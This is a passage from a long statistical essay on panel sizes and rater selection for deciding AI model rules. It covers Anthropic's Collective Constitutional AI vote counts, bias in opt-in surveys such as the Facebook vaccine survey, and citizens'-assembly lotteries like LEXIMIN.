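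Related rules therefore make it easier to get the whole list right but harder to avoid a disastrous panel. If 100 rules are identical, they count as one rule, and m in the formula drops to 1. But at 55–45, it takes about 270 raters to reduce the 16% risk of a disastrous panel to 5%, and about 540 to reduce it to 1%.

A cheaper remedy is to have a new random panel vote on each rule. The errors are then independent, even if the population divides identically on every rule, so the top row of the table applies instead of the bottom one. However, some errors become nearly certain. A developer who can accept 16 wrong decisions out of 100, but not a one-in-six risk of getting all 100 wrong, should spread the votes over different people.

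For unusual panels in general, Brustle and colleagues have a theorem about placing a facility such as a library. Each person is a point, and the panel picks the location with the smallest total distance to its members. Yes-or-no rules fit this description. A person's point is their row of zeros and ones, the distance between two rows is the share of rules on which they differ, and rule-by-rule majority voting picks the row closest to the panel as a whole. Write OPT for the average distance from people to the best outcome, so OPT is 0.1 if a vote by everyone leaves the average person with 10% unwanted decisions. For any T above 2, a random panel of

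k = 2 ln(1/δ) / ln(T² / (4(T − 1)))

members reaches an outcome within T × OPT of the best one, except with a probability of at most δ.

With T at 3, this gives 51 raters for a failure chance of 5% and 79 for 1%. If OPT is 0.1, a panel of 51 has at least a 95% chance of deciding no more than 30% of the rules differently from the population, however the rules are related. The number of raters grows only logarithmically as the failure chance shrinks, so 235 are enough to reduce it to one in a million. But the theorem doesn't help with the divided population above. OPT there is 0.45, so the limit is 135% of the rules, which any panel would meet. Brustle and colleagues show that the guarantee fails if T is lowered to 2, so this kind of result only helps where people mostly agree.

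For divided populations, a cruder argument works better. A vote by everyone has the minimum cost, so a panel's excess over that minimum is never negative, and a quantity that is never negative can't often be far above its average. With 101 raters, the average excess is less than 4% of the minimum, so the chance that a particular panel's cost exceeds the minimum by 75% or more is below 5%, for every population and every list. This argument weakens quickly when the allowed chance of failure is tiny, and there the theorem on outliers works better.

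### When every answer has a price

None of these standards gives a reason to stop at any particular number of raters, but the cost of asking them does. Meir and colleagues assume that getting one person's answer on one rule costs c, measured in the same unit as the harm one unwanted decision does to one person. If c is 2, asking one person about one rule is as bad as giving two people a decision they didn't want.

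A panel of k raters then costs cmk for m rules. In the worst case, it also leaves on the order of mn/√k extra people unhappy in a population of n. A larger panel raises the cost but lowers this number. The sum of the two is smallest when k is on the order of (n/c)^(2/3). The number of rules drops out because it multiplies both terms.

Meir and colleagues give only the order of magnitude, but the constant is easy to calculate. For large panels, the worst split leaves about 0.17n/√k extra people unhappy per rule, so the total to minimise is

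0.17n/√k + ck,

and setting the derivative to zero gives k = (0.085n/c)^(2/3). The table shows the result when an answer costs as much as one unwanted decision.

| Population | Best panel size | Share of the population | Worst-case increase in unwanted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| 1 million | 1,930 | 0.19% | 0.8% |
| 100 million | 41,600 | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The best panel size grows with the population, although the accuracy of a given panel does not depend on it. The ratio compares two numbers of people that both grow with n, while the cost of each answer stays the same. Going from 101 raters to 1,001 lowers the worst-case number of extra unhappy people by a little over 1% of the population. The 900 more answers are justified in a city of a million, where they spare about 11,500 people per rule, but not in a town of 10,000, where they spare about 115.

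The optimum of 1,930 raters for the city of a million assumes the least favourable split. If a developer knew that all its rules divided people 60–40, the best number would be about 300. The optimum also depends on how the raters are paid for. A citizens' assembly pays for travel, meals and rooms, so most of its costs depend on the number of members, not the number of proposals they vote on. The number of rules then no longer cancels out, and an assembly that votes on more proposals should be larger. Its best size is of the order of (mn/c)^(2/3), where c is the cost per member.

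### Votes per rule in Collective Constitutional AI

Since k counts the votes on one rule, it equals the number of people recruited only if everyone votes on everything. In general,

votes per rule = people × votes per person / number of rules.

Anthropic published enough about its Collective Constitutional AI experiment to work this out. The company ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project on Polis, an open-source website where participants vote on short statements and submit their own. A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the country on age, gender, income and geography. Participants also had to show some familiarity with generative AI, because people in pilot runs without that condition had submitted confused or off-topic statements.

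The organisers started the list with 21 example statements of their own. Participants could answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic gives an average of 34 votes per person, but dividing its total votes by 1,002 people gives 38. The figure of 34 matches the average number of votes per statement.

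The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant, unintelligible or technically impossible statements and reworded others. For example, it expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users. According to Anthropic, 275 public statements remained.

The 38,252 votes on 275 statements average about 139 per statement, which is this experiment's k and roughly one seventh of the number of people. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since the total includes "pass" votes and may include votes on statements that the moderators later removed. If the 21 examples were in addition to the 275, the average is 129. The votes were surely spread unevenly, because Polis shows different statements to different people and statements that arrived late had fewer voters left to reach. Without moderation, the average would have been just 34, so removing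 duplicates improved accuracy as much as recruiting three more people for every participant would have.

With 139 votes on each of 275 statements, the formula for settled rules gives a margin of 18 points, so a majority is secure if support is above 68% or below 32%. If all 1,002 people had voted on all 275 statements, the margin would have been 7 points. To identify the majority correctly on every statement where opinion splits 60–40 or wider, with a 5% chance of any error, the organisers would have needed 431 votes on each statement, or about 3,100 participants at 38 votes per person.

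Still, 139 raters were plenty for deciding the statements on this list by majority. Anthropic scored each statement's divisiveness as 1 minus the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree". The median score was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of about 87–13 if we ignore passes, far from the near-even splits that would leave the majority in doubt.

Anthropic selected statements by a score called group-aware consensus rather than by majority. The score is meant to prevent a large group from overruling a small one. Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and Anthropic multiplied the estimated chance that a member of one group agreed with a statement by the corresponding chance for the other group. It then took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution its own staff had written. The last statement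 included scored 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if the two agree equally.

This makes a statement with 80% support a close call, because it is near that line even though it is far from a tie. The median score was 0.70, so the line ran through the middle of the list, where many statements could have ended up on either side. If the 139 votes were divided equally between the groups, the score of a statement near the line has a typical error of about 0.05. A statement with a true score of 0.70 could easily have been included, and one with 0.75 could have been left out. The two groups are also evidence that answers to different statements were related, so the errors may not have been independent, although this effect would have been weaker because different people voted on different statements.

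Staff turned the selected statements into instructions for a model by merging those that overlapped and rewriting each in the form "Choose the response that…". For example, they combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one. The result, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles. Participants voted on the original statements but not on the final principles.

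Anthropic trained one model on this public constitution and another on the company's own, keeping everything else the same. Both scored about 72% on a general knowledge test and 85% on school mathematics. The public version showed less bias in all nine social categories of a test for stereotypes. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful, and the company's version had a barely significant edge on harmlessness. These results show that the public's rules made a working model, but not whether another panel of a thousand Americans would have chosen the same rules.

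### What panels of three and ten are for

Recent studies still use very small numbers of raters per item, often for reasons that have nothing to do with representing a population.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses two panel sizes for two purposes. It tests whether chatbots give advice similar to what people would give, using dilemmas written by a language model. Each dilemma has two possible actions, such as admitting fear to one's team or hiding it. Three raters checked whether each dilemma made sense, and any objection was enough to remove it, which eliminated 8% of the items. In a test with 100 deliberately mismatched items, the raters rejected 87%. These raters were looking for faults that any careful reader should notice, not estimating the majority view of a population.

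Ten other raters per dilemma then said which action they preferred, so k is ten, although the whole pool had 550 people. When Taubenfeld and colleagues judged the models against the human preference, they used only dilemmas on which at least eight of the ten raters agreed, partly to guard against sampling noise. The binomial formula implies that if the population is split 60–40, ten raters will favour the minority's action about 27% of the time, counting a tie as half, but will give it eight or more votes only about 1% of the time. The cut-off is less good at removing dilemmas on which the population is divided, since about 11% of those with an even split would pass it by chance.

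The study also compared the percentage of raters choosing an action with the percentage of a model's answers recommending it. When opinion on a dilemma is evenly divided, a percentage based on ten votes has a standard error of 16 points, so a model that matched the population exactly would still appear to be off by 12 points on average. Many models were off by close to 50 points, the largest gap possible when people are evenly divided, so the finding that models take sides where people are divided holds despite the small number of raters.

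In an OpenAI exercise, participants rated six criteria for a good answer to each request, from −10 to 10, and could also write and rate their own. Nobody else saw the criteria they wrote, so each of those has only one rating. If a developer adopted one as a rule because of that rating, it would be letting one random person decide, which can nearly double the number of unwanted decisions. One person is enough, though, to suggest a criterion for a later vote.

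*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends a panel of three for its statistical test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small tolerance. It does this across the whole dataset and usually needs about a hundred items, or about 300 human labels. In simulations, larger panels improved the test only slightly, and three made the most efficient use of the labels. This is a good reason to use three raters per item in this test, but it doesn't show that three people are enough to decide the correct label for a single item.

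Data from Omar and colleagues suggest how risky a panel of three would be. They measured agreement between human raters on 20 datasets, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the datasets in which people compared the output of AI systems scored below 0.2. In the simplest case, two answers are equally common overall and every item splits the population in the same ratio. A score of 0.2 then corresponds to a 72–28 split, and the majority of three random raters would side with the population's minority about 19% of the time. At 0.12, the score for one set of comparisons between generated images, that rises to about 25%.

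## Raters who are not a random draw

### Whose majority?

Before drawing a panel, a developer has to decide whose preferences the panel should match. Paying customers fund the product and probably know it best, but the same rules apply to free users. The public also includes people who never use chatbots but are affected by them, such as a teacher who marks essays that pupils wrote with one. Some effects cross borders, which is an argument for choosing the widest group, the world's population.

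The theorem's guarantee covers only the population from which the developer draws its raters, and a random draw requires a list of that population. A company has a list of its account holders, and postal addresses can serve for a country, but nobody has a list of everyone affected by AI, so users are the easiest people to reach. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews with users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries, but it includes no one who avoids Claude. Anthropic made identifying a target population the first stage of Collective Constitutional AI, but then narrowed that population by requiring participants to know something about generative AI.

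The error from leaving people out of a panel depends on how many are left out and how much their views differ from those of the people included. If a share u of the public uses AI, and support for a rule is d points higher among users than among non-users, then support among users is (1 − u) × d points higher than among the public as a whole. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. If the gap had been 20 points at both dates, a panel of users would have been off by 9.6 points at the earlier date and 7 points at the later one. The error shrinks as more people use AI, unless the remaining non-users are the ones who disagree most with users.

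### Where raters come from

Most developers do not draw raters from a list. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, label preferences inside a managed production system. The population behind such a panel is whoever signed up with the vendor, passed its tests and took the job.

The Community Alignment dataset is an example of careful data collection. Its creators, most of them at Meta, hired raters through a data-labelling platform in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, trained them all first, and checked their work with attention tests and human audits. HH, an older and widely used dataset, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, an average of nearly 1,500 each, whereas Community Alignment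 has 233,319 comparisons from about thirty times as many raters.

The rater pool in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is much broader, but it is not a random draw from any population. The paper includes a subset of 2,215 raters balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but avoids calling it "representative". It reserves that word for a separate survey of 15,000 people, which the polling firm YouGov also matched on education and region. Even a perfectly balanced subset would consist of people who do labelling work, and nobody knows how their views on chatbots differ from other people's.

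Other developers reveal less. Google's first report on its Gemini models mentions considering diversity of gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but Chalkidis could not tell whether those projects included collecting preferences.

Surveys about rules usually rely on volunteers too. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's survey on model behaviour lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that this introduced selection bias (a systematic difference between the pool and the population). In *CoVal*, a later analysis of the same participants, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) add that recruitment channels and people's choice to take part shaped the pool. They make no strong claims about how people in general would respond.

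Survey firms have a better method, though it costs more. A probability-based panel starts from a random sample of home addresses or telephone numbers, whereas an opt-in panel consists of people who signed up on their own, as Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* explains. In 2021, Pew put the same questions to three panels of each type, with 29,937 US adults in all, and found that the opt-in samples were about half as accurate (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*).

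OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic methods for setting AI rules, and some of them found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the more optimistic people also tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave in general. A panel of such people would probably approve permissive rules more readily than the public would.

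### A limit that more raters cannot lower

Suppose that on every rule, support in the pool differs from support in the population by at most b. The developer draws its raters from the pool at random, so a large enough panel will decide as the pool's majority would. The formula for the social-cost ratio still applies, but P, the chance that the panel picks the population's minority side, now depends on the pool.

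Take a rule with a minority share of p in the population. In the pool, that side can have a share of up to p + b. If this is below one half, a large panel almost always sides with the population's majority, and the ratio tends to 1. If it is above one half, a large panel almost always gets the rule wrong, P tends to 1, and the formula gives

ratio = 1 + (1 − 2p)/p = (1 − p)/p.

This is largest when p is as small as possible while the pool can still tip the other way, which is just above 1/2 − b. The worst-case ratio for a very large panel therefore tends to

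(1/2 + b) / (1/2 − b).

As with the original bound, the length of the list makes no difference.

| Largest gap between pool and population | Limit of the worst-case ratio | Extra people unhappy on a rule, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.08 | 4 in 100 |
| 5 points | 1.22 | 10 in 100 |
| 10 points | 1.50 | 20 in 100 |

Five people drawn at random from the population have a worst-case ratio of 1.218, which is a slightly better guarantee than a million raters from a pool that is 5 points off. A random panel needs about 23 members to match a pool that is 2 points off.

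The limit applies to large panels, but a small panel from a skewed pool can have a far higher ratio. Suppose one person in a million objects to a rule but 10% of the pool does. A majority of three raters from the pool will reject the rule 2.8% of the time. The ratio is then about 28,000, because accepting the rule would leave only one person in a million with an unwanted decision. This exaggerates the harm, since the expected share of people with an unwanted decision is still under 3%. With 101 raters from the same pool, the risk of rejecting the rule is almost zero.

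A gap between support for a rule among the pool of raters and in the population changes a large panel's decision only if it moves support across 50%. If 75% of the population wants a rule, a large panel will reach the right decision whether 60% or 90% of the pool supports it. A gap in the majority's favour even helps a small panel, because it makes the majority easier to find. Gaps are dangerous when a rule divides the population fairly evenly. If a rule splits people 60–40, a 5-point gap still leaves a majority on the same side, so a large enough panel will find it.

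### Daily users and the American public

A survey of Americans shows both outcomes. In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record series, based on answers from 51,993 people in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted answers of "somewhat worried" or stronger as worried.

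On this definition, 56% were worried that people would come to depend on AI and stop thinking for themselves, compared with 46% of those who used AI every day at work. For job losses, the figures were 64% and 54%. Both gaps are 10 points, but only the one on dependence turns a majority into a minority.

Although these are opinions about AI rather than votes on how it should behave, we can treat them as votes to work out what a panel would decide. Everyone not counted as worried is assumed to vote against. The table gives the social-cost ratio for the whole public, calculated from binomial probabilities.

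| Panel size | Dependence, drawn from the public | Dependence, drawn from daily users | Job loss, drawn from the public | Job loss, drawn from daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| 11 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| 101 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On dependence, a larger panel of daily users is more likely to side against the public's majority. A panel of eleven does so 61% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 more than 99% of the time. As the panel grows, the ratio approaches 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, while a panel of eleven drawn from the public averages 1.09.

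On job loss, a large panel of daily users decides correctly, but the bias shrinks the majority from 64% to 54%, which makes it harder to detect. Getting the chance of a wrong decision down to 5% takes about 33 people from the public or about 420 daily users. A panel of only eleven daily users does more harm on job loss than on dependence, because it still errs 39% of the time and each error disappoints more people.

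The example depends on how Anthropic reports its figures. Anthropic includes people who skipped a question or answered "don't know" in the total, so 46% worried does not mean that 54% said they were not worried. If more than 8% of daily users gave no opinion on dependence, the worried would outnumber the unworried among those who gave one, and the two majorities would agree.

The Anthropic survey's respondents are also not a random draw. YouGov took them from its online panel, which people opt into, and used quotas and weights to match the census (Good Authority, *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*). The viral result was from a December 2023 YouGov poll that appeared to show widespread Holocaust denial among Americans under 30. Pew asked a probability-based sample a few months later and found very little. An error that large is much less likely on ordinary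 questions about AI, but the Anthropic survey's percentages may be several points off.

Heavy AI users differ from the public on some questions and agree with it on others. About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and in private, and they were less worried than the public about every harm on the list. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public, and their views on eight specific areas of regulation were almost the same as the public's. A panel of these heavy users would have represented the public well on questions about regulation.

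Taubenfeld and colleagues report something similar for dilemmas about everyday behaviour. Their 550 raters were about equally inclined to favour a given trait whatever their nationality, age or gender. If groups agree, it does not matter much which of them supplies the raters. But this agreement is only indirect evidence, because people who take paid rating work could differ from others of the same age, gender and nationality.

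### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed that a small flaw in selection can produce a large gap between a pool and the population. Such a gap may go unnoticed. Meng gave an exact formula for the error of any sample average, whether or not the sample is random.

Mark each person in the population with a 1 if their answer is in the sample and a 0 if it isn't. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between these marks and people's answers, divided by k/n, the share of the population in the sample. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the marks depends only on k and n, and after cancelling, the result is

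error = ρ × √((n − k) / k) × σ.

σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which for a yes-or-no rule is √(p(1 − p)). The middle factor depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. If supporters of a rule are slightly more likely to take part, ρ is slightly above zero.

In a random draw from a population of n people, ρ is zero on average, and its typical size is 1/√(n − 1). Putting that size into the formula gives exactly the typical miss for balls drawn from a bowl. The size of the bowl hardly mattered in that example because ρ gets smaller as the population grows. When people select themselves, ρ need not be that small. For a fixed ρ and a fixed share of the population in the sample, the error grows with √n relative to that of a random draw.

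Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Comparing survey answers with the official results gave a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters, meaning that they were very slightly less likely to turn up in the data as such. With that correlation, the answers of 1% of all eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be off by about 2.5 points. A random draw of 400 people has the same typical error. Meng calls 400 the effective sample size, and for a panel the corresponding quantity is the effective number of raters, the size of the random panel that would be as accurate as the one a developer has. In general, it is roughly

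k / ((n − k) × ρ²).

Anthropic's survey is large enough to have a margin of error of only ±0.6 points, but that margin covers only random sampling error. With 52,000 respondents from about 270 million people, and ignoring weights, a correlation (ρ) of 0.001 between responding and the answer given would shift a result near 50% by 3.6 points.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample includes only people who took part. Meng could calculate it because the election result showed how people voted. Developers have no official count of what people want from a chatbot, so they can check whether their raters are unusually young or well educated, but not whether they are unusually fond of blunt answers.

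### A quarter of a million answers a week

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with another official count, the federal record of how many American adults had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine.

| Survey | Answers | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
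| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | invitations in Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | texts and emails to sampled households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | an online panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4 points |

Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size fell below 10 in April 2021. Its 250,000 weekly answers estimated the national vaccination rate no more accurately than ten randomly chosen adults would have. The survey was already 11 points too high in late March, and the true rate was approaching one half in April, so the survey must have shown a vaccinated majority before there was one. A panel recruited the same way and asked to vote on whether most adults were vaccinated would have made the same mistake.

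Facebook invited a random sample of its users to take the survey each day, but only those who clicked on the invitation answered, according to *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*. Even after weighting, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the survey's sample, compared with 39% of adults. They were less likely to be vaccinated, which accounts for part of the survey's error. The Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race and was still off by more than ten points in late May, so people who respond to surveys probably differ from others of the same education and race.

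The stage at which people begin to select themselves also matters. Suppose a survey firm invites 2,000 randomly chosen people and half of them answer. Self-selection operates only within those 2,000, so the population size in Meng's formula is 2,000. If taking part has a correlation of 0.05 with supporting a rule that divides people evenly, the result is off by 2.5 points. If instead 1,000 people volunteer out of 255 million adults, a correlation a hundred times smaller, 0.0005, puts the result off by 12.6 points. This is a strong reason to begin with random invitations even when many people will decline them. Axios-Ipsos had a response rate of about 50%, whereas the Household Pulse could not contact about a fifth of households.

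A small survey is not necessarily accurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official rate. In India, though, the larger survey was again less accurate. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey of 2,700.

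### Worth ten people, or thousands

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination, but they reject the criticism of its value. They say they designed it to spot local outbreaks and follow changes over time. A steady bias does little harm to either purpose.

They asked how large a random national sample would have to be to rank the fifty states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. On 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst days, it would have needed nearly 4,000 people. Earlier in the year it would have needed over 70,000, and by summer between 15,000 and 20,000. Bradley and colleagues counter that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so its bias was not steady. They too found that its ranking of states had improved greatly by May.

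Reinhart and Tibshirani's second objection is that people may answer incorrectly. Meng's formula treats recorded answers as true, and when they aren't, ρ combines the effects of who answered and what they got wrong. Bradley and colleagues agree that ρ then loses its simple meaning, but maintain that their effective sample sizes still hold because they calculate them from the total error. The same problem can arise with raters, for instance when some click through carelessly.

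The first objection matters more for panels, because voting on rules is a different task from estimating a percentage. If a pool's support for a rule differs from the public's by b, the pool estimates the public's support, p, no better than p(1 − p)/b² randomly chosen people would. For daily AI users, that limit is about 25 people on dependence and 23 on job loss, so they are almost equally poor at estimating both percentages. But the majority of a thousand daily users would almost certainly match the public's majority on job loss, while on dependence a single randomly chosen American would be more likely to match it.

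## Correcting a skewed pool with quotas and weights

A developer with a skewed pool of raters can pick a panel from it that matches the population on traits such as age and education, or keep everyone and give some raters' votes more weight. Most of the methods come from organisers of citizens' assemblies, who have dealt with skewed pools for years because few people accept an invitation to spend several days discussing policy.

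### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

Organisers usually fill an assembly in two stages. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool. Typically only 2 to 5% of people are willing to take part, according to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. A lottery then picks the panel from the pool, subject to quotas, which are lower and upper limits on how many members have a given trait. For a panel of 40, the quotas might require between 19 and 21 women.

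The Swiss assembly on AI is a typical case. The EPFL AI Center published figures for each stage.

| Stage | People | University education | Right-wing (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | From the canton of Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | – | – | – |
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| Willing and available for all four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% | 26.6% |
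| Became members | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% | 22.5% |

Only one invited person in forty ended up in the pool, and volunteers were better educated and less often right-wing than the other people who had answered. The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then set each volunteer's chance of selection so that the expected panel would match the targets as closely as possible. They replaced dropouts by the same method. The method corrected the surplus of graduates. The correction for politics is harder to judge because only three of the 37 members who stated a position (8.1%) were right-wing.

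The targets did not include opinions about AI, although the questionnaire covered them. About 37% of respondents felt positive about AI and 31% negative. The EPFL AI Center suggests that the technical topic may have discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI from answering. A panel that met the targets for age and schooling could therefore still have been unusually interested in AI or unusually positive about it.

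### Raising the lowest chance first

Quotas force organisers to give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If 70 of 100 volunteers are graduates and a panel of 20 must have 8 graduates, each graduate has an 11% chance and everyone else has a 40% chance. With six or seven traits, many different lotteries satisfy the quotas, and they can give individual volunteers very different chances.

Older software filled the panel one member at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but it left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced a lottery called LEXIMIN to prevent this. LEXIMIN draws a valid panel at random, with the probabilities set so that the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer is as high as possible. If several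 sets of probabilities achieve this, it raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible, then the third-lowest, and so on.

A pool of eight people shows the effect. A panel of two must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one young person and one older person. The pool contains one young graduate, one older non-graduate, three older graduates and three young non-graduates. The young graduate can serve only with the older non-graduate, which makes one valid panel, while the other six people can form nine. If the organisers picked one of the ten panels at random, the young graduate and the older non-graduate would each have a 10% chance of serving, and everyone else would have a 30% chance. LEXIMIN instead gives the young graduate's panel a 25% chance, so that all eight people have the same 25% chance of serving.

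Real quotas rarely allow perfect equality. Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the older software on ten real pools, including these four.

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older software | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
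| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

By June 2021, one British organisation had filled more than 40 panels with LEXIMIN. There are far too many valid panels to list, so the software starts with a few, finds the best lottery over them, adds the panel that would improve the lottery most, and repeats until no further panel would help. The result is a list of panels with the probability of choosing each, so organisers can make the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the chosen panel's number.

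LEXIMIN needs only the quotas and each volunteer's traits, but it equalises the chances of being selected only among volunteers. It could equalise them among everyone who received a letter, or across the whole population, only if everyone were equally likely to volunteer, and then there would be little need for quotas.

It also relies on what volunteers say about themselves. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN is vulnerable to manipulation because it raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones. A volunteer who falsely claims a scarce trait can become almost certain of a seat. Paid raters would have an obvious motive to do this, since they earn money only if the developer selects them.

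### Estimating who volunteers

The 2020 method of Flanigan and colleagues aims to give everyone in the population an equal chance of being on the panel. Suppose one person has a 1% chance of accepting an invitation and another has a 4% chance. If both are in the pool, the lottery should be four times as likely to pick the first person. Each person's chance of entering the pool, multiplied by their chance of being picked from it, is then the same. In general, the lottery selects volunteers with probabilities proportional to 1/q, where q is a person's probability of accepting, and a further step finds panels that match these probabilities and stay close to the quotas.

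Organisers can't observe q directly because they know the traits of the people who volunteered but not of those who ignored the letter. The method therefore compares the pool with a background survey of the population. If a trait is more common in the survey than in the pool, people with that trait must be less likely to volunteer. The calculation assumes that q is a baseline probability multiplied by one factor for each trait, so if living in a city raises the probability, it does so by the same proportion at every age.

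Flanigan and colleagues tried this on Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 people volunteered for the 110 seats. The background survey had 1,915 respondents. Flanigan and colleagues estimated that people were more likely to accept the invitation if they were highly educated, older, urban, male or non-white. The lowest estimated q for any type of person in the pool was 0.78%.

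The method can restore near-equal chances only if the recorded traits capture whatever makes people volunteer, the background survey represents the population, and everyone's chance of accepting, q, is above zero. It also needs enough invitations for the most reluctant people to appear in the pool. A useful check is to multiply the lowest q by the number of people invited and divide by the number of seats, which gives about 4.3 for the climate assembly. In simulations, chances stayed close to equal until invitations fell to about 15,000, where this ratio is about 1. The older software gave some people less than half of an equal share and others up to 1.3 times an equal share. The simulations assumed that the estimates of q were correct, so they did not test the estimates themselves.

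The result looks much worse for one trait that Flanigan and colleagues left out of their main analysis. Only four volunteers said they were not at all concerned about climate change, but a proportional panel would have had 6.5 such members. These figures imply that unconcerned people volunteered at a rate of about 1 in 890, compared with 1 in 35 overall. To get enough unconcerned volunteers on average, organisers would have had to invite nearly 100,000 people and then seat every unconcerned person who volunteered.

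### Equal chances and random panels

Giving everyone an equal chance of selection does not by itself make a draw random, as the coin toss between two towns showed. It does provide a guarantee, though a looser one than the guarantee for random panels voting on rules. *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?* (Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) proves it for panels drawn from the whole population. The paper represents people as points, with similar people close together. It measures a panel's distance from a person by counting the panel's members from the most similar to the least until they make up a majority, then taking the distance to the last member counted. Under any lottery that gives everyone an equal chance, the expected total of these distances across the population is at most four times the total for the best possible panel.

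The pool of eight shows how a lottery can give everyone an equal chance and still not be very random. After giving the young graduate's panel a one-in-four chance, LEXIMIN can spread the remaining 75% over all nine other panels, or over only three in which each older graduate always serves with the same young non-graduate. Everyone has a 25% chance either way. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) write in *Maximally Random Sortition* that the usual software produces lotteries over only a few panels, which can make one volunteer's selection depend on another's.

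De Azevedo and Gölz instead pick uniformly from all panels that meet the quotas. Drawing random panels until one met the quotas would in principle do this, but it would take far too long. They therefore count the valid panels with an efficient algorithm and use the counts to sample one directly, which worked for 78 of 86 real pools. The drawback is that volunteers' chances of selection become less equal. Across 47 of the pools, the lowest chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A slower version is designed to match LEXIMIN's chances and otherwise keep the lottery as random as possible, but in one example only two steps towards those chances could be completed in the time available.

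The advantage of maximally random panels shows up in traits that have no quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one trait at a time and checked how often panels met them anyway. Maximally random panels did so more often than panels from the usual LEXIMIN software, which in many cases had no chance of meeting them. This matters for votes on AI rules because people's opinions on the rules have no quotas. A maximally random panel comes as close as the quotas allow to a random draw from the pool, so if the volunteers like AI more than the public does, the panel will too.

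### Weights and what they cost

Raters don't have to fit into a room as the members of an assembly do, so a developer can keep its whole pool and give more weight to votes from underrepresented groups. The usual weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

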